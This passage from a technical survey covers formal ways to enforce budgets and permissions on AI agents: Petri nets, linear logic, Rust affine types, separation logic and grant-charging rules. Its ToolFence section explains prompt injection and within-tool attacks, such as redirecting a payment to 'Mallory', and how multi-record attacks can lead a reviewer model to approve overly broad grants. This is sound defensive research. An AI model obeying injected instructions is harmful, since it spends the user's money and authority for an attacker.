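Permissions mostly concern what must never happen, and the two notations differ in how they can express this. If a logical theory consists only of a net's transitions written as rules, adding a rule never invalidates a proof. Anything the theory proves about the net therefore stays true when transitions are added, even one that creates approvals without consuming anything. In their 1994 tutorial, Engberg and Winskel criticize such theories as specifications for this reason, comparing them to a program logic in which every true statement stays true after arbitrary GOTO commands are inserted. "No second order" cannot be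 a theorem of such a theory, because one more rule could make it false. It has to be a statement about the theory, such as Garg and colleagues' results, or about one particular net, such as an invariant. Engberg and Winskel's own version interprets formulas in one net at a time and, with some additions, can express impossibility directly.

Linear logic makes it easier to write down who granted something. A formula can require that the manager says "approval". A plain net has only a mark in a place, so the designer must ensure that only the manager's decision puts it there. The agent can also send a proof to another machine for checking. Logic is also more compact for choices: *DeepLL* (Papoulias, 2025) uses a single formula with & for a step with two possible outcomes, where the net needs two branches.

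Nets make it easier to see which actions can happen at the same time and which compete. The look-up and order transitions share no places, so neither can affect the other. The order and transfer transitions both take marks from "budget", but five marks are enough for one order and two transfers. If the company issued a third transfer permit, three transfers would leave only two budget marks and block the order. A reader can see this risk by following the arcs that leave "budget", but a reader of the formulas would have to compare every rule that mentions a unit.

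### Coloured nets

In a plain net, all the marks in a place are alike, so an approval for a lamp would also work for a chair. In a coloured net, each mark carries data, called its colour. A transition can have a guard, a condition on the data in the marks it would take. When an agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the call's arguments with that data and lets the transition fire only if the guard is true.

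The manager's approval might carry a supplier, an item and a price limit of $300. The budget can become a single mark with a number on it, initially 500. The guard on the order transition is then:

```
call.supplier = approval.supplier
and call.item = approval.item
and call.price ≤ approval.limit
and call.price ≤ budget.balance
```

An order for $300 removes the approval and replaces the budget mark with one that carries 200. Garg's budget(N) works the same way. The invariant now adds the numbers on the marks instead of counting them, so the balance plus the money spent is always $500.

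If only finitely many data values are possible, a coloured net is shorthand for a larger plain net. Gu and Zhu describe the conversion, which creates one place for each combination of an original place and a value. A balance of up to $500 in whole cents would need 50,001 places, which is too many to draw, but the conversion is useful for proofs because each kind of approval gets its own place. For example, lamp orders can never exceed lamp approvals, even if there are spare approvals for chairs. Gu and Zhu suggest that an approval could carry a digest, a short code computed from the exact item approved. If the guard compares this digest with that of the item in the call, nobody can use the approval for a different item.

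A guard can check only what its marks and the call contain. If the approval doesn't specify a delivery address, an order that sends a lamp to a thief's address will pass. Gu and Zhu leave checks on arguments to a separate validator, which their guarantee does not cover.

### ToolFence's three kinds of place

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a gateway for AI agents as a coloured net. The gateway defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A list of permitted tools can stop an injected call to a tool that the task doesn't need, but not what Li and colleagues call a within-tool attack, where the agent calls the expected payment tool with the attacker's account number.

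Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate language model turns the user's request into grants. Each grant names a tool and its effect, sets a number of uses, and has a rule for every argument. An *attested* argument must equal a value fixed in advance from the user's request or a trusted record. A *derived* argument must come from the output of a particular tool in the current session, such as the one that read the bill. The agent may choose *free* arguments itself, so they are meant for details that carry no authority.

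The net has three kinds of place:

- **Stage** places show how far the task has progressed.
- **Capability** places hold the grants, with their argument rules and remaining uses.
- **Evidence** places hold the outputs of tools.

Evidence can supply the value of a derived argument, but no transition turns evidence into a grant. If a web page contains the sentence "the user has approved this payment", that sentence goes into an evidence place and does not authorize the payment.

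For a proposed call c and a grant γ, the guard is:

```
g(c, γ, μ) = StageOK(s, γ)
           ∧ ToolEffectOK(c, γ)
           ∧ BindOK(args(c), γ, D)
           ∧ free(γ) > 0
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and μ is the current marking, which includes the stage s and the evidence D. The four conditions are that the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the grant, every argument satisfies its rule, and the grant has a use left.

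Two counters keep track of uses. If the guard is true, the monitor moves one use from *free* to *held* in the same indivisible step, before the tool runs. A receipt confirming success uses up the held use and advances the stage. Proof that the call did not run returns the use to *free*. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays held until someone establishes what happened. If we add a place for completed uses, each of these moves takes one mark from one place and puts one in another, so:

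```
free + held + used = uses granted
```

Simultaneous or failed calls cannot change this sum, so a grant for one payment allows at most one payment, provided the receipts are correct.

### BillPay and Mallory

In Li and colleagues' payment example, the user authorizes one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay. The capability place holds a grant with that recipient, that amount and one free use. Then the agent reads some content that an attacker has altered, and the name "Mallory" enters an evidence place. Consider two calls that the agent might propose:

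```
send_money(BillPay, 100)
send_money(Mallory, 100)
```

The second call has the right tool, amount and stage, but BindOK is false because the grant fixes the recipient as BillPay. The monitor refuses the call before reserving anything, so the grant keeps its free use. Every condition holds for the first call, so the monitor reserves the use, the payment goes through, and the receipt moves the task to the stage "sent". The grant then has no free use left for another payment to BillPay.

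This design would need some changes to work for the purchasing agent. ToolFence's counters count calls rather than dollars. They can allow one payment of exactly $300, but a $500 balance shared by payments of varying size would need a number that falls by the amount of each payment. ToolFence also exempts tools that only read data from the limit on uses, so the agent could keep making paid price look-ups after the third unless the designer classed them as payments.

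### Adding a missing grant

The initial grants may omit a step that the task needs. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a file, and the agent finds that it must first search a cloud drive. When no grant covers a call, ToolFence refuses it and can record a pending proposal with the tool, the arguments and the current stage. The proposal does not change the rules or the marking. A reviewer, normally a second language model isolated from the agent, then approves or rejects it. If the reviewer approves it, the controller adds a transition rule and a grant mark in one step. The agent must then propose the call again, and the monitor checks it against the full guard.

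Approval by this route covers a class of future calls. The reviewing model's prompt includes a warning about this and lists where each argument must come from, but omits the proposed values. ToolFence also stores approved patterns and can reuse them in later sessions without another review. It does not carry over the values, so a later payment still needs a recipient from the later request.

Adding a grant also changes the sums in the invariants. The total number of uses stays fixed only between approvals, so if the reviewer issues a second payment grant, the agent can make two payments and every count will still be correct. A company that wants a firm limit of one order must keep the reviewer from issuing order approvals.

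### How well ToolFence stops attacks

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models as the agent: GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-max, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. None of them is among the strongest models of 2026. In every test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the grants and acted as reviewer. They used four existing benchmarks and compared ToolFence with up to 12 other defences. The results for Qwen3-max are typical. The percentages are attack success rates.

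| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text is | No defence | ToolFence | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Content the agent reads | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB | Content and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 10.4% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% | 10.1% |
| AgentLAB | Several records in a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.2% |

ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack rate in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues could complete. It tied with two other systems on AgentDojo, so that benchmark no longer separates the best defences. Without attacks, ToolFence reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that Qwen3-max completed only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL, which converts the request into a program and tracks where every value comes from, also stopped all the AgentDojo attacks but completed only 43.1% of the tasks. On a sample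 of 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took an average of 10.3 seconds, the undefended agent 6.3 and CaMeL 81.7.

Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using Llama 3.3 on ASB. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the ability to add grants, attack success barely changed, at 4.8%, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack instead of 44.3%. The guard therefore provides most of the protection, while the reviewer mainly helps the agent complete its tasks.

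A further test measured how much each condition in the guard contributes, using 551 proposed calls: 285 unauthorized, 227 legitimate and 39 model errors. Checking only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorized calls. Adding a check on the origin of the arguments lowered this to 81%, adding the stage lowered it to 41%, and adding the limit on uses lowered it to under 2%. The monitor accepted every legitimate call throughout. Li and colleagues had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test themselves, so the percentages partly reflect how many of each they included. This may help explain why stage and use limits seem to matter far more than argument checks here, contrary to the Llama result.

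The five unauthorized calls that still passed all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The check on the number's origin succeeded because the number was in the request. A derived argument has a similar weakness, because an attacker who can edit the bill file can insert an account number that will satisfy the rule.

ToolFence fails most often on AgentLAB, where attacks succeed in 29.4% of cases on Qwen3-max, 38.3% on Llama 3.3 and 20.1% on GPT-4.1-mini. The attacks spread their instructions over search results, emails, calendar entries and files, so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. Li and colleagues report that the reviewer may then approve a grant that is too broad. These rates may understate the danger, because the benchmark replays attacks its designers prepared against a different model,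 while an attacker who knew how the reviewer worked could tailor the text to it.

### When the grants themselves are wrong

A language model also writes ToolFence's initial grants. It never sees the attacker's content, which removes one source of error, but it can still misread the user. To limit the damage, the controller takes each tool's effect and reusability from a trusted list instead of the model's answer, although a language model also classifies the tools for that list. The controller also checks that any words the model cites as evidence occur in the request. Neither measure shows that the model understood the words correctly. If someone writes "order the desk lamp, and replace it if it arrives damaged", the model might issue two order grants at once, and the net would correctly enforce the mistaken limit of two orders.

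Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such mistakes. A grant that is too narrow makes a task fail, which lowers the completion rate, but one that is too broad has no visible effect unless an attack exploits it.

The same problem affects any net, because an invariant preserves only the total the net started with. Gu and Zhu therefore make a correct starting marking one of the conditions of their safety proof. If the starting marking contains an approval that no human gave, the system can reach an unsafe state even if every later step follows the rules. For the purchasing agent, the gateway should take the approval from the manager's recorded decision and the $500 from the finance office's records, rather than let a model infer either from the wording of a request.

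## Building single ownership into types and program proofs

A specification can be correct while the gateway's code is wrong. If a programmer copies the balance into two variables and spends from both, the agent can exceed its budget even though the Petri net forbids it. A compiler can catch this kind of mistake before the program runs. A program proof can also establish a limit on how often the program performs a costly step.

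### Budgets that a program can move but not copy

The programming language Rust has affine types. Each value has one owner at a time, and passing a value to a function moves it there, after which the compiler rejects any use of the old name. But Rust copies simple values such as whole numbers, so a budget stored as a plain number isn't protected from reuse. The programmer has to wrap the number in a new type that doesn't allow copying.

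Here is a sketch for the purchasing agent, with units of $100 as before:

```rust
pub struct Budget   { units: u64 }      // no Copy, no Clone
pub struct Approval { item: String }    // no Copy, no Clone

impl Budget {
    pub fn split(self, n: u64) -> Result<(Budget, Budget), Refused> { ... }
}
fn start_helper(money: Budget) { ... }
fn place_order(approval: Approval, money: Budget) { ... }

let (own, share) = budget.split(2)?;    // own has $300, share has $200
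start_helper(share);                    // the $200 moves to the helper
place_order(approval, own);             // takes the approval and $300

start_helper(share);                    // error E0382: use of moved value
```

The `split` function takes the original budget and returns two new ones, so `budget` can no longer be used. The first call to `start_helper` takes `share`, so the last line fails to compile. A second order fails in the same way because `place_order` has already taken the approval. Calling `share.clone()` to get a second copy also fails, with error E0599, because the type has no `clone` method.

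These types behave like the consumable assumptions in Δ. The catalogue credential can have a type that allows copying, like a formula in Γ.

The compiler tracks whether a variable such as `share` has moved, but not how much it was worth (here, $200). The line `budget.split(6)` therefore compiles even though the budget has only five units, and the shortfall appears only when the program does the subtraction at run time.

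### A catalogue of budget overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) built a Rust library on this pattern and collected reports of the overruns the library was meant to limit. The budgets cover calls to language models, which providers bill by the model token.

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent orchestration frameworks, the toolkits that run agents and connect them to models and tools. Each had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either offered a budget or token limit or had an issue about runaway cost. Searches for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that a maintainer acknowledged, 14 as feature requests and five as borderline. In one incident, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. The largest reported loss was about $2,150.

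The 110 cases fall into eight clusters by cause:

| Cluster | Cases |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing context (the text sent to the model) | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No working budget limit | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents at once | 11 |
| Provider settings that the framework silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

A second person labelled the cases independently. Khan reports agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.837 for four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. For the eight clusters it was only 0.44, and Khan calls them exploratory. (The same section of the paper also states, in contradiction, that nobody measured agreement on the clusters.)

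The higher figure does not validate the count of 63. The raters gave one of the two bug labels to 82 of the 110 cases. Khan separately divided the cases into groups of 63, 28, 14 and five, and acknowledges that this division can't be recovered from the labels.

The catalogue also doesn't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly because they had overruns. As a check, Khan selected 20 projects by popularity alone and found qualifying reports in 12 of them, though only one person coded that sample. The two samples show that overruns recur across independently written frameworks.

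### What the library enforces

Khan's `Budget` type has functions to create, spend, split and merge budgets. The last three take ownership of the budgets they act on, as `split` does in the sketch. Khan wrote nine small programs that break the ownership rules, and the compiler rejected all nine.

The function that creates budgets is a weak point, because any code that can call it can increase the total available to spend. Khan restricts its use to a short list of approved files. A reviewer should read those files first, since the ownership rules protect only budgets that already exist.

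The rules don't check units either. Khan's delegation example compiles even though its comment describes setting aside $0.01 and its code passes 10,000 units, which is $0.10 at the library's stated unit of a thousandth of a cent.

Khan argues for affine rather than linear types on practical grounds. An agent may not need its whole budget, which is the usual case, but a function may also stop early because of an unrelated error, and linear types would require extra code at every such exit. Dropping a budget can only cause underspending, so the limit still holds, but the program can lose the helper's unspent $200 without a compiler warning. Khan notes that Move, a language for digital assets, rejects programs that drop an asset, but it needs its own virtual machine.

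The library enforces the dollar limit with ordinary arithmetic at run time. Before each model call, it estimates the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the budget, refusing the call if the budget is too small. Afterwards it can refund the difference between the estimate and the cost the provider reports. The types prevent the program from spending the same balance twice, but the limit holds only if the estimate is high enough and the provider's report is accurate.

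A high estimate ties up money. The default estimator reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Its estimate can still be too low for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden text that the limit on the reply's length does not cover. Khan also simulated providers that under-report usage. When providers reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and when they reported a fifth, all of them did. The purchasing agent's order is an easier case because its $300 price is known before the call.

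### Testing the limits

In Khan's main experiment, three child agents share a budget of 60 units. In the faulty version, written in Python, each child checks the balance, calls the model and then records the cost. While one child waits for the model, the others also check the balance, so all three read the full balance. Each call costs 23 units, so together they spend 69.

Khan compared this program with four alternatives, running each 30 times. The versions with a lock let only one child at a time check the balance and reserve money.

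| Program | Budget | Children served | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |

Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs are close to repetitions of a single result. Some of the zeros also reflect how the tests were set up. With 60 units, the split version gave each child 20, but the estimate for a call was 31, so it refused all three calls and did no work. The locked Python program completed one call with the same 60 units. The last program had a much shorter prompt and used one unit per call, so it could not have exceeded the budget even without the lock.

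The compiler's rejection of faulty code is stronger evidence for the types. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways: giving two children the same budget, cloning the budget, and using the parent's budget after splitting it. None compiled. A Python programmer has to remember the lock, whereas one who uses the `Budget` type gets an error message. The same error can still occur in Rust if the program keeps the balance in an ordinary shared counter instead of using that type.

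For a single agent, the types made no difference to whether spending stayed within budget. In a test with a retry loop and a $0.02 limit, five existing setups went over budget in all 30 runs: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, LangGraph with an added cost check, and the LiteLLM proxy. The first three limited steps rather than dollars, and the other two checked the cost only after each call. The Rust library never went over, but neither did a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate and checked before each call, so the library's advantage over the five setups came from checking first.

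Khan also added the library to Rig, a Rust agent framework. Four agents sharing a $0.05 limit spent $0.04. This version kept the total in a shared pool, which it checked at run time, and used affine types only for the amounts reserved for individual calls. A company with several agents may well want the same combination, because a shared pool avoids leaving each agent with too little money to do anything.

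### Separation logic

Affine types give each value one owner. Separation logic extends this idea to proofs about programs. A statement in the logic describes the resources a piece of code owns, usually locations in memory. For example, `own ↦ 3` means that the code owns the location `own`, which holds the value 3.

The separating conjunction P * Q states that the resources divide into two separate parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. It resembles ⊗ in linear logic. The statement `budget ↦ 5 * budget ↦ 5` can never be true, because one location cannot be in both parts.

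A proof about a program takes the form {P} C {Q}: if P holds before C runs, Q holds afterwards. Le (2025), in *Compositional Verification in Concurrent Separation Logic with Permissions Regions*, explains the two rules that make such proofs manageable. Under the frame rule, {P} C {Q} also gives {P * F} C {Q * F}, so a proof about an order need not mention the rest of the ledger. The concurrency rule combines separate proofs about programs that run at the same time. Suppose the agent places its order while the helper pays $100 for delivery:

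```
{own ↦ 3}              order             {own ↦ 0}
{share ↦ 2}            deliver           {share ↦ 1}
────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
{own ↦ 3 * share ↦ 2}  order ‖ deliver   {own ↦ 0 * share ↦ 1}
```

Each proof uses only its own balance, so the result holds whichever payment happens first. If both programs used the same balance, its owner could not give it to both, and the rule would not apply.

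Fractional permissions let two programs read the same data. For example, the agent and the helper may both need to read the approval to see which item the manager chose. A program with the full permission, written as 1, can read and write a location, while one with a smaller fraction can only read it. The agent can split the permission on the approval record into two halves and give one to the helper. Neither can then change the record until one program holds both halves. In Le's example, a program with permission ½ calls a function that needs ¼. The program keeps the other ¼ during the call and has ½ again afterwards.

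These fractions divide access to an amount without dividing the amount. A program with half the permission on a $500 balance can read the balance but cannot spend $250 of it. To share the money, the agent has to split the balance between two locations.

### Proving that there are at most three look-ups

Some proofs also treat a permitted number of steps as a resource. *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic* (2011), by Atkey, combines statements about memory with consumable credits, such as one credit for each element of a list. Iris, a widely used framework for separation logic, has a similar extension. *A cost-aware logical framework* (2021) attributes it to Mével and colleagues, who also introduced time receipts. Each step consumes a credit, so credits set an upper limit on the number of steps, while receipts show that a program has taken at least a certain number.

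Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026), in *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits*, present a version built on Iris that suits the look-ups well. W(n) stands for n work credits. The programmer marks each costly operation with a `tick`, and two rules govern the credits:

```
W(n + m) ≡ W(n) * W(m)         credits can be split and recombined
{W(1)} tick {done}             each tick uses up one credit
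```

No rule creates credits during a proof. Moine and colleagues prove that if a program's proof starts with n credits, no run of the program performs more than n ticks. They checked this theorem by computer.

To apply this to the purchasing agent, put one `tick` in `look_up`, just before it sends the paid request. The following program looks up prices until it has used its allowance or has no items left:

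```
compare(items, n):
    if n = 0 or items is empty: stop
    look_up(first item)
    compare(remaining items, n − 1)
```

The claim is that n credits are enough for `compare(items, n)`, whatever the list contains. The proof is by induction on n:

1. If n is 0, the program stops without a look-up and needs no credits.
2. If n is greater than 0 but the list is empty, the program also stops, and the credits are left over. The theorem allows this.
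3. Otherwise, split W(n) into W(1) * W(n − 1). The look-up uses W(1), and the frame rule preserves W(n − 1). By the induction hypothesis, those credits are enough for `compare(remaining items, n − 1)`.

So `compare(items, 3)` needs three credits and makes at most three paid look-ups, even if the list has 50 items. Without the test for n = 0, a list of four items would lead to a fourth look-up with no credit left, and the proof would fail there.

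The credits exist only in the proof. When the program runs, the variable n keeps the count, and the proof shows that the count is correct. If the programmer mistakenly put `tick` on successful answers instead of requests, the proof would allow any number of failed requests, which the company also pays for.

Moine and colleagues also handle limits that need not be divided between parallel tasks. If the agent and the helper work at the same time, their work adds up, so they have to divide the work credits. But the longest chain of steps, which the paper calls the span, depends only on the slower of the two, so each can receive a full copy of the parent's span credits. The logic labels each copy with its task so that neither task can spend the other's. This matters for agents with deadlines, because a company can give both agents the same ten minutes even though it has to divide a $500 budget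 between them.

### Separation between approvals

Separation can apply to more than memory. *Bifurcation Logic* (Galmiche, Lang and colleagues, 2025) defines A * B to mean that A and B hold on separate branches of the future that never rejoin. Its example comes from the film *Crimson Tide*, in which a submarine receives an order to launch nuclear missiles. Two officers independently check the code in the message, and their results form a composite key. Once the executive officer authenticates this key, the captain can access the key that releases the weapons. The formula for the composite key uses * to express that the two checks are independent.

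A company could use the same logic to describe an order that needs separate approvals from the manager and the finance office, but not to describe the budget. Galmiche and colleagues point out that one location may have different values on two branches. A $500 balance could likewise appear in full on both.

### Code and choices outside the proof

The compiler enforces ownership rules only within the program it checks. To send $200 to a helper in another process, the gateway has to turn the budget into a message, which is as easy to copy as a signed credential. Khan's affine type works only within a single Rust process, and budgets that span machines need a shared record.

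The programming language is also an obstacle, because none of the 21 frameworks in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. Most are in Python, which has no affine types, so Khan's Python version marks a budget as used and checks the mark at run time. The proofs with work credits apply to a small research language, and a company would have to redo them for its real gateway. Khan has not proved that the compiled Rust program respects the dollar limit, and estimates that a proof with tools based on Iris would take about 12 person-months.

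A type checker also can't predict whether the model will request two look-ups or 20, because the compiler checks the gateway's code before it runs and the model chooses its tool calls while it is running. The gateway therefore needs a run-time test, such as the one for n = 0. A proof can then cover every sequence of requests, because it doesn't depend on which ones the model makes.

If the model writes a program instead of making separate tool calls, a compiler can check the whole program before any of it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents submit code in the programming language Scala. Access to a file, a network or another resource requires a capability, here an ordinary value in the program, and the types record which capabilities each piece of code can use. For example, the library can give the agent access to a folder for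 one block of code, and code that tries to keep that access for later does not compile. Odersky and colleagues treat the model and its code as untrusted, but they have to trust the compiler, the library and the system that runs the code.

This controls where and for how long the agent can use a capability, but not how often. Within its block, the agent can open the folder any number of times. To limit the agent to three paid look-ups, the library's look-up function would still have to count them.

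## Choosing which grant a call spends, and changing grants safely

When two grants cover the same call, a gateway that counts uses correctly still has to choose which one to spend. Petri nets and linear logic allow either choice, since either of two enabled transitions for the call may fire, and a proof may use either of two suitable assumptions. But the choice determines what is left for later calls, so giving an agent more authority can stop it from finishing its task.

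### Widening a grant

Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that may delete object A once and object B once. The agent has two grants, {A} for deleting A and {B} for deleting B, each good for one deletion. The ledger lists {B} first. The gateway uses first-fit allocation, charging each call to the first listed grant that covers it and has a use left.

Now someone widens {B} to {A,B}, which is good for one deletion of either object.

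| Deletions | With {B}, {A} | With {A,B}, {A} |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both succeed | A succeeds, B fails |
| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then A | The second fails | Both succeed |

After the change, deleting A uses up {A,B}, and the remaining grant doesn't cover B. Yet the agent can now delete A twice, which the task was never meant to allow.

Two ordinary checks would miss this. Comparing the old and new grants one call at a time finds no lost permission, because the new grants cover every individual call that the old ones covered. A trial run also succeeds if the agent happens to delete B first.

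Listing {A} before {A,B} would make the sequence A, B work again, since deleting A would then use {A}. In general, if two grants differ only in what they cover and one covers everything the other does, the gateway should spend the narrower one first, because the wider one can still cover any later call the narrower one could have. Reordering doesn't prevent the second deletion of A, though, because two grants still cover it.

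### Why no charging rule serves every sequence

No order of spending two overlapping grants works for every task if each covers a call the other doesn't. Suppose an agent holds the grants {A,B} and {A,C}, each good for one use, and its task needs either A then B or A then C. The gateway can complete either task by spending {A,C} on A in the first case and {A,B} on A in the second. But both tasks start with the same call, so a gateway that decides using only the calls so far must spend the same grant on A in both cases. If it spends {A,B}, a later call to B fails, and if it spends {A,C}, a later call to C fails.

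The argument assumes that the gateway follows a fixed rule, has no information about future calls, charges each call immediately and never changes a charge. Under those assumptions, every rule also has some widening that breaks a task. Suppose that, when {A,B} and {A,C} are both available, the rule charges the first A to {A,B}. With the narrower grants {B} and {A,C}, the sequence A, B works because only {A,C} covers A. Widening {B} to {A,B} breaks the sequence, because the rule then charges A to {A,B} and leaves no grant for B. If the rule charges A to {A,C} instead, the sequence A, C works with {A,B} and {C} but breaks in the same way when someone widens {C} to {A,C}.

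The result comes from *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (Barth and Mitchell, 2006), which studies digital music players that enforce licences for individual songs or groups of songs. An authorization algorithm is online if it decides which rights to use as actions occur. Barth and Mitchell prove that every online algorithm is non-monotonic, meaning it allows some actions under one licence that it refuses under a more flexible one.

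Phones faced this problem when a listener held several licences for the same song. The Open Mobile Alliance, which set standards for protected content on phones, told players how to choose between them. For example, a player uses a licence with a date limit before one that limits only the number of plays, since the dated one will expire anyway. *Allocating User Requests to Licenses in the Open Mobile Alliance DRM System* (Triantafyllou, Stefaneas and Frangos, 2011) gives a case where this hurts the listener. One licence allows a single play of song A or B before the end of the month, and another allows ten plays of A or D. If the listener plays A, the player uses the dated licence, and the listener can no longer play B. If the player had used the other licence, the listener could still play B and would have nine plays of A or D left.

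One proposal is to label each licence to show whether the next use will exhaust it and whether it covers more than one thing. The player avoids licences for which both are true, and asks the listener if there is no other choice. Asking is sensible because the listener knows which songs they want to hear later, information the player lacks. The listener may also value one song more than two others together.

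Proving that each choice is valid doesn't rule out such losses. In *Formal Specification and Verification of the OMA License Choice Algorithm*, Triantafyllou, Ouranos and colleagues verified that OMA's rule only chooses licences that are valid at the time. In their example, Alice has one licence for a single play of song A or B, and another that covers A and C. She plays A under the first licence, which is a valid choice, but she can then no longer play B.

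### Comparing the ways to charge

First-fit is easy to predict. Anyone with the list of grants and the calls so far can work out the balance of every grant, and the order of the list shows which grant the writer wants spent first. But the order becomes part of the specification, so moving a line can break a task.

The gateway could instead search for any assignment of grants that covers a call. This helps if a single call has several effects. With {A,B} and {A}, first-fit rejects a batch that deletes A and then B, while a search would charge A to {A} and B to {A,B}. It doesn't help if the deletions come in separate calls, because the gateway has to choose a grant for A before it sees B. The search can also be slow. Barth and Mitchell show that, for licences of the kind used in industry, deciding whether a licence authorizes a sequence of actions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast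 in every case. They solve a restricted version efficiently as a network-flow problem. Roughly, each use is a unit of flow that must pass through a grant that covers it, and each grant has limited capacity.

Delayed charging gets around the impossibility argument. After the first A, the gateway records that one use must be deducted but doesn't yet choose the grant. It allows each new call as long as some assignment of calls to grants covers that call and all earlier ones. If B comes next, the gateway must charge A to {A,C}, and if C comes next, it must charge A to {A,B}. Barth and Mitchell propose a similar scheme in which the player charges at once but can revise its past choices. Their algorithm uses linear negation, which turns a resource into a demand for that resource, and they prove that the algorithm is monotonic and stays within the licence.

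The disadvantage of delayed charging is that the ledger no longer shows definitively whether any one grant has been spent. If the manager asks whether the agent has used her approval, the answer may depend on the next call. If the grants are two departments' budgets, revising a charge would also move a cost from one department to the other after the purchase. Delayed charging therefore suits interchangeable uses, such as look-ups from two prepaid packages, better than approvals from named people.

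Banning overlap removes the choice, since only one grant can ever cover a call, but it also prevents useful arrangements such as a shared pool that two departments can draw on after using their own. Barth and Mitchell's other proposal is less strict. They identify the largest set of licences for which a monotonic online algorithm exists, and suggest replacing any other licence with an approximation from this set.

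The caller could also name the grant to spend, as Alice does in Bowers and colleagues' system when she builds a proof from particular credentials. An agent may have more information about its next steps than the gateway has. But a language model often picks one step at a time, and an attacker's text could cause it to waste a grant. The gateway would still have to check that the named grant covers the call.

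### Two lists of grants in Agenra

Shivakumar and colleagues chose first-fit for Agenra and concentrated on checking changes to the list. In their main example, an agent has to send Alice, once, the public fields of a private report. The agent reads the report, runs a tool called Sanitize that keeps only the public fields, looks up Alice's address in a trusted directory and sends the message.

Every effect needs a grant from two lists. One contains what the user permits for this task and the other what the application permits, and each keeps its own counts. If the user allows two sends and the application allows one, the second send fails. The gateway handles a call as follows:

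1. It works out the effects from the arguments. A message with two recipients counts as two sends, even if both addresses are the same.
2. For each effect, it reserves one use from the first suitable grant on each list.
3. If either list has no suitable grant left for some effect, it cancels all the reservations and refuses the call.
4. It checks the remaining rules, such as whether the message text came from Sanitize.
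5. It charges both lists and then runs the tool, with no refund if the tool fails.

### Keeping tasks working and keeping them safe

A change of grants raises two separate questions. Safety asks whether the new grants exclude every forbidden effect. Preservation asks whether every sequence of calls that worked before still works, provided that the tools and services return the same results. In symbols:

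```
Adm(P, A) ⊆ Adm(P′, A′)
```

P is the user's list, A is the application's list, and P′ and A′ are their new versions. Adm is the set of call sequences the gateway admits.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested changes to the deletion grants against six required workflows: deleting A, deleting B, and deleting both in either order, whether in one batch or in separate calls. They forbade deleting the same object twice or deleting a third object, C.

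| Change to {B}, {A} | Workflows kept | Permits a forbidden sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Widen {B} to {A,B} | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Add a second {A} at the end | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Give {B} two uses | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Widen {A} to {A,C} | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove {A} | 1 of 6 | No |
| Swap the two grants | 6 of 6 | No |

Adding a second {A} keeps every workflow working but permits two deletions of A. Removing {A} is safe but breaks almost every workflow. In a separate test of 67 systematic policy changes, 22 blocked useful work, five permitted something forbidden and two did both. A review that checked only for excess permission would have missed most of these problems.

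### Comparing the old and new ledgers

There are too many possible sequences to test each one, so Agenra proves preservation with a simulation. This is a list of pairs, each with a state of the old ledger and a corresponding state of the new one. The two starting states must be a pair on the list. For every pair and every effect, if the old ledger can cover the effect, the new one must be able to cover it too, and the resulting states must also be a pair on the list. By induction, every sequence that worked under the old grants also works under the new ones.

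Widening {B} to {A,B} fails this test on the second call. Both ledgers start with one use in each grant. When the agent deletes A, the old ledger charges {A} and keeps {B}, while the new one charges {A,B} and keeps {A}. A simulation would have to pair these two states, but only the old ledger still allows the agent to delete B, so no simulation exists.

Under first-fit, three kinds of change always preserve workflows: raising a quota, adding a grant at the end of the list, and swapping two neighbouring grants that never cover the same effect. The proof for a raised quota shows that every grant always has at least as many uses left in the new ledger as in the old one. If the old ledger charges the fourth grant, for example, the new ledger also has a use left there, so it charges either the fourth grant or an earlier one. If it charges the fourth, both balances fall by one, so the new balance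 is still at least as large as the old. If it charges the second, the old ledger must have had no uses left in that grant, because first-fit would otherwise have charged it. The new balance there can't fall below zero, so it is still at least as large as the old one.

The swapping rules allow some grants to overlap. For example, Agenra accepts a change from {A,B}, {A,C}, {D} to {D}, {A,B}, {A,C}, even if {A,B} also gets a second use, because only {D} moves past other grants and it shares nothing with them. It rejects a swap of {A,B} and {A,C}, which both contain A.

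### What Lean proves and what remains trusted

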